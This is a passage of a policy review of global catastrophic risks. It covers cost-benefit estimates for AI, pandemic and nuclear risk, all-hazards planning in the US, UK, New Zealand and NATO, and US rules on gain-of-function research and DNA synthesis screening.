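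Shulman and Thornley also give a single benefit figure for the whole package. Of the $320 billion they itemise, about $300 billion is for biological threats, including $122 billion for the early-warning network. They allow up to $10 billion for AI, which accounts for more than half the risk in their own estimate. The package as a whole could pass a cost-benefit test even if some of its parts would fail, so an official choosing between vaccines and AI research would need a separate calculation for each.

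### Estimates for Australia and for AI

*Mapping Australia's Risk Landscape* (Graham, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) compares global catastrophic risks with the hazards that Australian planners usually deal with. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (Tseng, Chen and Hwang, 2025) estimates Australia's expected losses at about US$4.45 billion from pandemics and US$3.58 billion from nuclear war. Tseng and colleagues do not say what period these sums cover, so they are more useful for comparing the two risks than for setting a budget. Any policy would also prevent less than the full expected loss, since no policy removes the whole risk.

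*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a different kind of model, in which a planner who wants what is best for humanity must decide whether to develop AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. ("P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI leads to human extinction.) Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without such AI and could grow by 30% a year with it, but the AI might kill everyone at once. The paper calculates the highest probability of extinction the planner would accept.

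The answer depends mostly on how much people gain from becoming richer. The planner's utility from consumption C is:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here θ measures aversion to risk. If θ is above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), so extra wealth eventually adds almost nothing. If θ equals 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, which has no upper limit. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts a 45% chance of extinction when θ is 1, but only 0.28% when θ is 1.5 and about 0.001% when θ is 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, because most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1. They also caution that a number derived from individual behaviour may not describe humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

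The 0.28% figure also depends on a less visible assumption, implied by the results, that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life has zero value in the model. When θ is 1.5, this gives them 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so even limitless wealth could add only half a per cent. If they consumed only 30 times the zero-value amount, the same equations would give a tolerable risk of about 11%, so a reader can accept the model and still reject its conclusion that almost no risk is worth taking.

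Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk if nobody could stop AI development. With θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and 25% to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later. These figures don't translate into budgets for today's governments, because the model's economy grows eightfold in about seven years, so giving up seven-eighths of consumption is equivalent to becoming rich about seven years later. The figures also assume that the planner removes the risk completely, which no research programme can guarantee.

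Other economic models give less extreme results. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, described one by the economist Charles Jones in a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Jones found in 2025 that spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk could be justified even if future generations are given no weight. In his main version of the model, the figure was above 8%.

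### Objections and replies

The probabilities in these calculations rest on judgement. Nobody has observed a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people, so analysts estimate them from near-misses, statistical models and trends in technology. The published estimates may also be too high as a group. Shulman himself told Open Philanthropy in 2013 that people who think a risk is large are more likely to write about it.

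Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates don't have to be accurate, only above some low value. Their second argument doesn't depend on unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a yearly chance of 1%. Lowering that chance to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures in their package would cost. This is a good reply for most of the package, but it doesn't support the spending on AI and nuclear war. It also depends on a judgement that the measures would prevent one such pandemic in five.

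Discounting is harder to settle. At 7% a year, a life saved in ten years counts for about half as much as one saved now, and a life saved in a century about 1/870 as much. Economists justify discounting mainly on the grounds that money spent now could earn a return elsewhere and that people prefer benefits sooner. Neither is a convincing reason to value later people less. Leigh points out that, at 5% a year, Christopher Columbus's life would be worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today.

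Shulman and Thornley largely avoid this problem because their benefits arrive within a decade and remain even at a 7% discount rate. Analysts who count distant generations have to deal with it. Tseng and colleagues, who looked 1.6 million years ahead, found that any discount rate above 0.0001% a year gave unreasonable results for some levels of risk, including negative benefits. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of climate economics, discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year to allow for a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance that humanity would go extinct.

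Another worry is that vast stakes can make almost any reduction in risk seem worth paying for, however small. Leigh cites an estimate that future people could outnumber everyone who has lived so far by a billion billion to one. If so, a programme that cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 billion billion would save a billion expected lives. A government that followed this reasoning could justify very heavy taxes and deep cuts to medical care to pay for reductions in risk too small to detect.

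Shulman and Thornley accept this objection to using the longtermist argument as a basis for government policy. Their own method limits the stakes to the lives of 330 million Americans. At $7 million each, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of losing all of them is worth only about $2.3 million. This limit also means that the method gives little weight to the difference between a disaster that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone. They would therefore let governments fund some extra measures, such as refuges to help civilisation recover, up to the amount present citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. That amount could be considerable, since many people would think it especially terrible for their generation to be the last.

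Cost-benefit analysts also tend to assume that a government will adopt a policy and run it well. For example, Shulman and Thornley's package includes reviving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States can't do without Russia. They do consider whether voters would tolerate a policy. Because cost-benefit analysis is based on what citizens are willing to pay, they expect its recommendations to go little beyond citizens' own interest. But voters can tolerate a policy without wanting it, especially when its success would be invisible. A favourable ratio may therefore persuade civil servants whose rules require one without winning over voters.

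Advocates can multiply a policy's net benefit by the chance that their campaign will secure it. If a campaign has a 1% chance of winning a treaty worth $10 billion, its expected value is $100 million. A campaign with a 30% chance of winning a change in laboratory rules worth $1 billion has an expected value of $300 million, so the smaller reform is the better target. Advocates can also choose measures with everyday uses. The risk researcher Seth Baum told Open Philanthropy that preparations would probably win political approval more easily if people could also justify them for hurricanes and droughts. A minister with the power to adopt a policy should be warier of discounting it by its chance of adoption, because the minister's decision to dismiss it as infeasible may be what stops it.

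### Robustness under deep uncertainty

Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when experts can't agree on the probabilities, or even on how to model a problem. The main alternative to expected benefit in such cases is robustness. Analysts look for a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of possible futures, rather than the one with the best average result. Robert Lempert, who worked on the cross-cutting themes of RAND's assessment, helped develop a version called robust decision making. Analysts test a proposed plan in a computer model against hundreds or thousands of futures and identify the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan to deal with those failures and test it again.

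An invented example shows how the two approaches can lead to different choices. A government can afford either a stockpile of influenza vaccine or a programme of masks and air filters, and the next severe pandemic could have any of three causes. The table gives the number of lives each plan would save.

| Next severe pandemic | Vaccine stockpile | Masks and air filters |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 100,000 | 60,000 |
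| Coronavirus | 0 | 50,000 |
| Unfamiliar engineered virus | 0 | 40,000 |

If the other two causes are equally likely, the stockpile saves more lives on average whenever the chance of influenza is above 53%. Experts who put that chance at 40% and 70% would therefore recommend different plans. The government can choose without settling their dispute by comparing each plan's greatest regret, which is the most lives that could be lost by choosing it instead of the other plan. The greatest regret is 50,000 lives for the stockpile, if a coronavirus comes, and 40,000 for the masks and filters, if influenza comes, so the masks and filters are the more robust choice.

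This approach suits hazards for which Willis and colleagues would not rely on probabilities. Kemp and colleagues, who want more research on the worst climate outcomes, also consider expected benefit an insufficient guide to climate catastrophe. But analysts still have to decide which futures to include, and one far-fetched scenario can change which plan has the smallest regret. If they leave it out, they are in effect judging it too unlikely to matter. Robustness also does little to help a finance ministry decide how much to spend in total. Leigh acknowledges that expected values are hard to apply when nobody can specify the probabilities, but he would keep cost-benefit analysis as a disciplined way to think about the scale of the loss.

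The two approaches can work together. Shulman and Thornley could test their package against many combinations of risk, cost and effectiveness, and report where it stops being worthwhile. On their cautious assumptions, that happens when the reduction in risk falls below about 0.06 percentage points. An official who doubts the estimate of 0.1 points could then see how wrong it would have to be to change the decision.

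### Collections of proposals

Global Catastrophic Risk Policy's *Policy ideas database* (2022) collects policy recommendations from researchers on existential risk and sorts them into categories. Its stated focus is ideas that are specific, feasible and effective. Readers have to contact the organisation for full access. A collection like this can give officials more proposals to compare when debate would otherwise centre on a few well-publicised ideas. It can also show where researchers have identified a danger but proposed little to do about it.

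A policy's inclusion in a database is weak evidence that it would work. It shows that someone recommended the policy, and even frequent recommendations may not be independent, because researchers in a small field read and cite one another. To rank the policies, someone would still have to estimate each one's cost and effect on risk, and explain both estimates.

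## National plans that cover many catastrophes at once

Floods, explosions and epidemics all require working communications, hospital beds and somebody with the authority to make decisions, so disaster agencies can prepare much of their response before they know which hazard they will face. Emergency planners call this the all-hazards approach. *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), by Rumtin Sepasspour, applies it to global catastrophes, where policy usually deals with one risk at a time. Sepasspour once worked in the Australian prime minister's department and later co-founded Global Shield, which campaigns for this kind of policy.

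### Two kinds of all-hazards policy

Overarching policies manage global catastrophic risk as a whole, while cross-cutting policies act on one area that several of the risks affect, such as infrastructure, health, foreign policy or finance. Strengthening the electricity grid is a cross-cutting policy, because a solar storm, a cyberattack or a nuclear explosion could each cause long power cuts. Engineers who rebuild a grid for other reasons should also take these dangers into account.

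Sepasspour divides overarching policy into seven functions. The table gives a concrete measure for each, mostly from American law and British practice.

| Function | Example |
|---|---|
| Govern | Put one minister or senior official in charge of the whole set of risks |
| Understand | Assess all the risks together at fixed intervals, as the GCRMA requires |
| Prevent | Open crisis hotlines between rival powers, to make several kinds of war less likely |
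| Prepare | Plan how to supply civilians after power, transport and water have failed |
| Respond | Run one national crisis centre that can coordinate departments whatever the cause, like Britain's COBR |
| Communicate | Send emergency alerts to phones, as the British government did to about 500,000 people during a storm in January 2026 |
| Collaborate | Agree with allies in advance to provide relief supplies |

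Prevention is the hardest of these to do in a general way, but Sepasspour argues in *A new "all-hazards" approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* (2023) that the threats have common drivers, including geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advance. Geopolitical competition encourages states to build nuclear weapons and rush AI development, so an agreement that eased this competition could lower both risks. Few governments want less growth or technology, so diplomacy is the most promising way to act on these drivers.

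### The American annex

The GCRMA has two parts. The first is the risk assessment, which Willis and colleagues researched. The second, in Section 824 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, is a plan for keeping people alive after a catastrophe.

The secretary of homeland security must add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, the documents that set out how federal departments work together in an emergency. The annex must contain a strategy with four aims:

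- meet civilians' basic needs, such as food, water and shelter
- coordinate the response with state, local and tribal governments, companies and relief organisations
- encourage people and communities to be ready without relying on government relief
- arrange for allied countries to provide relief goods and services

The strategy must also describe how the government would alert the public when a threat is growing, increase the domestic supply of critical goods, and tell people in advance which services to expect.

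The most demanding part is that planners must assume several layers of critical infrastructure have already failed, possibly including transport, communications, energy, health care and water. They must also assume that state and local governments are in equal trouble or can barely function, and that the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or can't help much for some other reason. Planners must also explain how the strategy would work if the infrastructure stayed out of service for a long time.

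American disaster relief normally assumes that help can come from outside the disaster area. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, states and localities respond first, and the federal government helps when the disaster is too big for them. If a hurricane cuts off a town, trucks can bring food from the next state, which has fuel, open roads and working telephones. Planners working under Section 824 can't count on any of these.

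The annex legally covers events less severe than a global catastrophe. The U.S. Code defines a catastrophic incident by extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area", so a very bad hurricane could qualify. This makes the annex easier to justify to people who doubt that a global catastrophe will happen. But an agency could prepare for a regional disaster and neglect the harder problem of a disaster that leaves no region with resources to spare.

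Section 7306 of the act requires FEMA's administrator to lead an exercise that tests the strategy within one year of the annex's completion. The secretary must report to Congress on the exercise within a year after it. Congress gave the risk assessment a one-year deadline but set none for the annex, so the exercise and the report will never fall due if nobody writes the annex.

Congress also left out an interagency committee that might have kept the work going. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, the original bill would have created the committee to assess the risks, develop the strategy and judge whether existing plans would keep the government running in each type of catastrophe. The final act omits the review of continuity plans as well, and it gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

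As of October 2026, the department does not appear to have published the annex, and it is unclear whether anyone has written it. There is also no sign that FEMA has held the exercise. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026), updated in July 2026, reviews the large exercises that FEMA runs every two years and does not mention the act. The 2020 exercise was about cybersecurity, but FEMA cancelled most of it because the agency was busy with COVID-19. The 2022 exercise simulated an earthquake in the Pacific Northwest, and the 2024 exercise simulated a hurricane in Hawaii.

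The current exercise, which began in April 2026 and runs into 2027, comes closer to Section 824. In its scenario, terrorists use cyberattacks to damage critical infrastructure. The participants include Colorado and the trade association for private electricity companies. The stated objectives mostly concern coordination, information sharing and public messaging during a cyber incident, and none is to keep a population supplied through months without power. FEMA does not publish the results of these exercises. In 2020 GAO found that the agency had no formal way to track what it learned from them, and the department has since set one up.

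### Changes at FEMA

FEMA has been under threat of drastic cuts for much of the time since January 2025. President Trump created a council to review the agency and dismissed everyone on the advisory council that Congress had established. Kristi Noem, then co-chair of the review, repeated his calls to eliminate FEMA in its existing form. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026) cites news reports of a dispute within the review council over halving the staff, and a GAO finding that recent staff cuts had worsened FEMA's longstanding workforce problems. The Department of Homeland Security, which contains FEMA, also lost its funding on 13 February 2026. Two weeks later, many expected a long shutdown, according to the *Legislative Update* (2026) from NEMA, the association of state emergency managers.

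The FEMA Review Council approved its final report on 7 May 2026. According to KPMG's *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report*, the council wants states to lead disaster response and FEMA to concentrate on catastrophic incidents and national coordination. It also recommends standards for catastrophic planning and exercises, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026). FEMA might have more time for large disasters if it no longer handled small ones, provided it kept enough experienced people. The danger is that states would take over capacities that FEMA now holds, even though planners are meant to assume under Section 824 that state governments have been disabled.

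The council expects its changes to take two to three years, and many need legislation. In September 2025, a House committee voted 57 to 3 for a different reform, which would take FEMA out of the Department of Homeland Security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025*. The bill's text (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2025) gives FEMA an all-hazards mission that explicitly includes catastrophic incidents. Unless Congress also amended Section 824, the duty to write the annex would stay with the secretary of homeland security, who would no longer oversee FEMA. Congress and the administration were still considering reforms in September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (2026).

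The upheaval makes voluntary progress on the annex less likely, because managers who are losing staff and waiting to learn which department they will belong to have little reason to start a difficult plan that nobody is demanding. This doesn't prove that the upheaval delayed the annex, which had no deadline and may already have been stalled.

### The British plan

The UK Government's Resilience Action Plan, published in July 2025, has three objectives: to keep assessing how resilient the country is, to help the whole of society prepare, and to strengthen the public bodies that handle emergencies. Much of the plan concerns capacities that would be useful in many disasters. It also describes internal plans for each catastrophic risk, which set out what the Cabinet Office and the responsible department would each do (UK Government, 2025).

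In July 2026 the UK Government (2026) reported on the plan's first year. The table gives the main results and the work that remained.

| Area | Done by July 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| National capabilities | Assessment of all 23 response capabilities, with a team assigned to challenge it for the first time | Work on the weaknesses it found |
| Pandemics | Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history; new strategy in March 2026 | Report on the exercise, due in winter 2026 |
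| Conflict | Start of a Home Defence Programme and revision of the "War Books", the plans for how departments would respond to war | National exercise in 2027 |
| Outside scrutiny | Pilot of independent expert panels in December 2025 | Full programme |
| Public | Updates to the government's preparedness website | Household advice and a campaign, due later in 2026 |
| Law | Call for views on the Civil Contingencies Act, the main emergency law | Review due in March 2027 |

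Britain has made far more visible progress than the United States has made on Section 824. But the British government tests its capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios, which leave out highly unlikely variations. A good result would therefore show that the country is ready for a severe flood or pandemic, but would be much weaker evidence that it is ready for a year without normal harvests. Outsiders can't check even its readiness for a flood or pandemic, because the capabilities assessment is internal. Much of the published evidence measures effort, such as the number of civil servants who have taken crisis management training (4,500 since 2023).

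The government has at least begun to prepare for a wider range of scenarios. Before COVID-19, its pandemic planning assumed an influenza pandemic, but it now covers all five routes by which diseases spread. Officials are also reviewing the national risk assessment so that it can consider several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027.

Engagement with people outside government has been weaker. A committee of the UK Parliament warned that the lack of engagement would make public support harder to win, and asked for yearly progress reports on the plan. Wilton Park's *Strengthening national resilience* (2026) reports that participants at a conference complained of complacency and an "island mentality" that understates how much Britain depends on other countries.

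### New Zealand's omission

In 2025 New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet drafted a briefing on long-term resilience to hazards. Boyd and Wilson (2025) praised it for looking ahead, but criticised it for concentrating on familiar local natural hazards and leaving out global catastrophic risk. They want the briefing to cover large-scale nuclear conflict, volcanic eruptions with global effects and bioengineered pandemics.

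The omission matters because New Zealand could suffer badly from a catastrophe that never touched its territory. A nuclear war in the northern hemisphere might leave its towns and farms intact but cut off imported fuel, medicines and machine parts. Earthquake plans usually assume that help and supplies can still come from abroad. Boyd and Wilson also argue that current methods treat symptoms and ignore the systemic forces behind the risks, a point similar to Sepasspour's about common drivers.

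### A minister or a chief risk officer

Britain assigns each risk to a lead department. The health department plans for pandemics, for example, because it has the experts and already works with hospitals. But a catastrophe can overwhelm many departments at once, and no department has much reason to plan for another's failure.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began a policy series on managing these risks with a paper on how governments can understand them better. CSER blames governments' poor understanding on short-term political incentives and on failings in the civil service, including poor risk management, too little technical expertise and a failure of imagination. It recommends that governments manage risk better, make better decisions about the future, consider extreme risks as a whole, use futures analysis better and increase their own scientific capability.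 CSER thinks senior officials can start on these without waiting for political reform. Later papers in the series were to cover mitigation, preparation, response and communication.

A government could put one person in charge of this work, usually proposed as either a minister or a chief risk officer. In 2021 a House of Lords committee called for a government chief risk officer, but ministers created a Head of Resilience instead. A minister can argue for money in cabinet and has to answer to Parliament, but may change jobs within a year or two. A chief risk officer could stay longer and challenge departments' estimates, but could not overrule the ministers who run them. A country could reasonably have both, with the officer publishing an independent judgement and the minister having to respond to it.

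Britain has gone part of the way towards having a minister responsible for resilience. In December 2023, a minister chaired a resilience subcommittee of the National Security Council and made a yearly statement to Parliament (UK Government, 2023). Pat McFadden then introduced the 2025 plan as Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office post, but the security minister introduced the 2026 report. On 16 July 2026, the Lords' National Resilience Committee heard from Angela Eagle, the security minister, and Roger Hargreaves, a Cabinet Office director, neither of whom has resilience in their title (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

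The government is also trying out chief resilience officers in five areas: Northumbria, Cumbria, Greater Manchester, Suffolk and London. It was still filling the last post in July 2026. The trial may show whether a named leader improves cooperation between councils, hospitals and emergency services, but not whether a national officer could persuade the Treasury or the Ministry of Defence to do something expensive.

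### NATO's resilience commitments

Global Shield has turned to NATO because a national plan is easier to neglect if no other country is monitoring it. NATO members promise in Article 3 of their treaty to maintain and develop their "individual and collective capacity to resist armed attack". NATO regards civil preparedness as part of this promise and describes resilience as both a national responsibility and a collective commitment. Its seven baseline requirements cover continuity of government, energy, uncontrolled movements of people, food and water, mass casualties, communications and transport. In 2022 members agreed to set national resilience goals and share them with each other, according to the European Centre of Excellence for Civilian Crisis Management's *NATO and Societal Resilience*.

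At The Hague in 2025, NATO members pledged to spend up to 1.5% of GDP on resilience and related security investments by 2035, in addition to 3.5% on defence. For the United States, with a GDP of roughly $30 trillion, 1.5% is about $450 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley's whole package of catastrophe measures would cost over ten years. But the pledge also covers the defence industry and network security, and it does not clearly define what counts. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that NATO can define and measure military capability but has no equally clear standards for resilience.

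Jobe Solomon leads Global Shield's work on NATO. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes his aim as turning Article 3 commitments into "enforceable standards and measurable outcomes". In RUSI's *From Tehran to Brussels* (2026), he warns of creative accounting. Under NATO's earlier pledge to spend 2% of GDP on defence, some members counted border security and military pensions. Sweden, a leader in civil defence, has considered counting its military aid to Ukraine towards the 1.5%.

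Solomon proposes that NATO publish rules on what counts, set aside part of its innovation funds for resilience projects, and guide national spending towards the seven baseline requirements. He would model this guidance on NATO's existing targets for military capabilities.

NATO would have trouble enforcing such standards because, as the NATO Association of Canada points out, it has no power to mandate them for infrastructure. The European Union does have that power, and its 2022 directive on critical entities set harmonised minimum standards for essential services, including energy, health care, drinking water and food, according to OSW's *The resilience of the European Union and NATO in an era of multiple crises* (2025). Solomon wants NATO's guidance to match the EU's where possible. This could give the standards legal force in most European members, but not in the United States, Britain,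 Canada or Turkey, where the main pressure would come from public comparison with other allies.

NATO members reported their resilience spending for the first time at the Ankara summit in July 2026. Associations representing Europe's electricity, water, telecommunications and hospital sectors welcomed this in Eurelectric's *Joint Critical Infrastructure Statement on NATO Resilience* (2026). They said the pledge must not become "an accounting exercise", but did not call for binding standards. So far, no one can enforce either the spending target or the reporting.

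### Shared capacity against specific measures

General preparation can be a better investment than specific preparation when expected deaths are spread across many risks. In an invented example, a country faces five risks, each of which accounts for a fifth of its expected deaths. A general measure, such as robust emergency communications, would reduce deaths from every risk by 10%, and so reduce the total by 10%. A specific measure at the same price would reduce deaths from one risk by 40%, but the total by only 8%. If that risk instead accounted for 60% of expected deaths, the specific measure would reduce the total by 24%. With these figures, the specific measure is better whenever the risk it targets accounts for more than a quarter of expected deaths.

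People's views on all-hazards policy may therefore depend on how they think the danger is divided among the different risks. Ord estimates that AI poses a greater risk than engineered pandemics and nuclear war combined. Someone who accepts this should want a large effort aimed specifically at AI, especially if food stores and emergency radios would be of little use against it. People who distrust all such estimates have more reason to pay for capacities that would help in almost any disaster.

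Unforeseen risks strengthen the case for general capacity. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. They recommend that governments ask what they would need to be able to do across many varied scenarios, instead of preparing for the few most likely ones. The choice of scenarios still matters. The United States once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and this skewed the list towards that threat.

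Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on four types of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities, which supports the case for all-hazards planning. But when they counted only capabilities that could stop the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system's deployment qualified in 32%, the highest share. They judged that existing institutions could handle some of the work in biological and cyber crises, but much less of it if developers lost control of an AI system. The researchers did the ratings themselves and had covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice, so they treat the numbers as illustrations.

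Critics of general resilience also object that it does little to prevent the worst man-made disasters. There is a partial reply based on the three layers that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe. The chance of extinction is the chance that a disaster starts, multiplied by the chance that it then becomes global, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Halving any one of these halves the result, so resilience can reduce the risk of extinction as much as prevention can. This argument is strong for a nuclear winter, in which stored food and new food sources could keep many people alive. It is weak for an AI system that defeats attempts to recover, because preparation may hardly change the chance that the disaster kills everyone. General resilience also can't undo the deaths that happen before recovery begins.

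The objection about accountability has more support in the record. The GCRMA spreads its duties widely, and nearly four years after it became law there is no public sign of the annex. Britain has named lead departments and reports every year, but does not publish the results of its main assessment. A programme against a single danger is easier to judge. An agency that searches for asteroids can report how many it has found, and it is clearly responsible if the search stops. Governments could make general plans easier to judge by giving each capability an owner, a deadline and a published test. Congress could start by giving the annex the same one-year deadline as the risk assessment.

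## Policies against engineered and natural pandemics

Ordinary public health measures end most outbreaks. Health workers find the sick, isolate them and trace their contacts, as they eventually did in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, which killed about 11,300 people. In 2017 researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed a separate term, "global catastrophic biological risk", for sudden disasters that governments and companies could not control even by working together. The pathogen could arise naturally, escape from a laboratory or come from a weapons programme.

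Contact tracers can't keep up once infections run into the millions, and hospitals soon fill. People planning for a catastrophic pandemic therefore put more weight on preventing dangerous pathogens from being made, and on protecting the people who run power stations and food depots so that they can keep working. The historical record is a poorer guide to engineered pathogens than to natural ones, because an attacker could plan around a country's defences.

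### Oversight of risky research

The earliest officials can act is when a scientist applies for funding. The White House approved a new policy on risky research on 20 July 2026. It replaces a 2024 policy that relied mainly on lists of pathogens and types of experiment, according to a law firm's briefing, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*.

The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers research on any biological agent if the work is intended to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, and the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it evade immunity or treatment, and reconstructing an extinct one. A second category, "potential" dangerous research, covers projects that could produce such an outcome. These can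 receive funding only if a new independent body finds that they fall outside the banned category.

Lead researchers must attest in writing to how they classify a project and keep checking that classification as the work proceeds. If a project reviewed by the new body may have crossed into the banned category, they must stop work at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy also bans funding for research in "countries of concern". According to the virologist Wain-Hobson in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a footnote extends the main ban to mirror organisms. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, and some scientists fear that they could threaten all life on Earth.

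Even some supporters of tighter control dislike the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are broad enough to hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, federal health officials say they do not intend to impede basic research or vaccine and drug development.

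Wain-Hobson supports the ban. In *Headwinds and harm* he accuses its critics of confusing ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, and challenges them to name one case in which the dangerous kind helped to produce a test, drug or vaccine. This is a strong challenge to the most extreme experiments, but much of the dispute is about which experiments count as dangerous. Researchers and universities must judge whether a project has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome or only the potential for one. They face the penalties if they judge wrongly, so a cautious university will drop some harmless projects.

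The policy applies only to institutions that receive federal funding, although an interagency group will consider rules for private research. It also doesn't cover most purely computational work. Scientists may use software to design a new agent, but the policy applies once they propose to make it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

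### Gene synthesis screening

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it from a typed sequence. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his company and others check these orders. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The customer check matters because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

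American screening began with voluntary guidance in 2010, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. The Biden administration later made screening a condition of research funding, and President Trump ordered a replacement for its framework in May 2025. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. The table draws on *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, and *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* by the Chinese journalist 王 (2026), who relays experts' comments from the magazine *Science*.

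| | What the US policy requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Recipients of federal life-sciences money must use certified suppliers | Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals |
| Suppliers | Certified suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more DNA or RNA units, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years | Suppliers that sell only to private customers |
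| Benchtop machines, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory | New machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised | Machines already in use, which makers may offer to replace or buy back |

The main improvement is independent testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Until now, suppliers have largely vouched for themselves. But NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that it has enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a buyer could spread purchases among several suppliers, none of which would see them all.

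Even a few suppliers that don't screen can undermine the screening done by the rest. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If four in five suppliers screened, and nine in ten of those caught a given order, a malicious buyer who chose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen would always succeed. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave malicious buyers unsure which companies are lax.

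Many suppliers want a law that covers everyone, because a company that skips the checks saves money and can take orders its competitors refuse. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would go further than the funding rule. The Senate bill would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis providers to screen, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

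British guidance from October 2024 recommends that suppliers screen orders and customers but does not require it. The European Commission included screening in its proposed biotechnology law (ARI, 2026), which will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends putting screening on the agenda of US-China talks. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers who want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty. This incentive has little effect on suppliers with no American customers.

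### Early detection

Doctors often discover a new disease only after several patients with odd symptoms reach hospital. Standard laboratory tests don't help much, because each detects a particular pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software sorts them by origin, so it can in principle reveal a virus nobody was looking for. Sewage is a convenient source because one sample covers thousands of people, including those without symptoms. Testing swabs from air travellers and wastewater from aircraft can detect a virus as it enters a country.

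New viruses are hard to detect in sewage because very little of the genetic material there comes from any one human virus. Suppose, for illustration, that one fragment in 100 million belongs to a new virus when 1% of a city catches it in a week. A sequencing run of 25 billion fragments would include about 250 from the virus. If only 0.01% of the city caught it that week, the run would include two or three, which analysts could easily miss. Detecting an outbreak a tenth of the size takes roughly ten times as much sequencing.

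Shulman and Thornley's $122 billion early-warning network comes from a published design for a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor wastewater and waterways across the United States. Its designers estimated that it would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. In *Threat Net*, Sharma and colleagues (2022) proposed a much cheaper network that would sequence samples from patients at 200 hospitals for $400 million to $800 million a year. In their model, it had a 95% chance of detecting a new virus like the one that causes COVID-19 by the time ten patients had reached emergency departments and 79 people in the country were infected. This result assumes that hospitals sample the right patients and laboratories report quickly.

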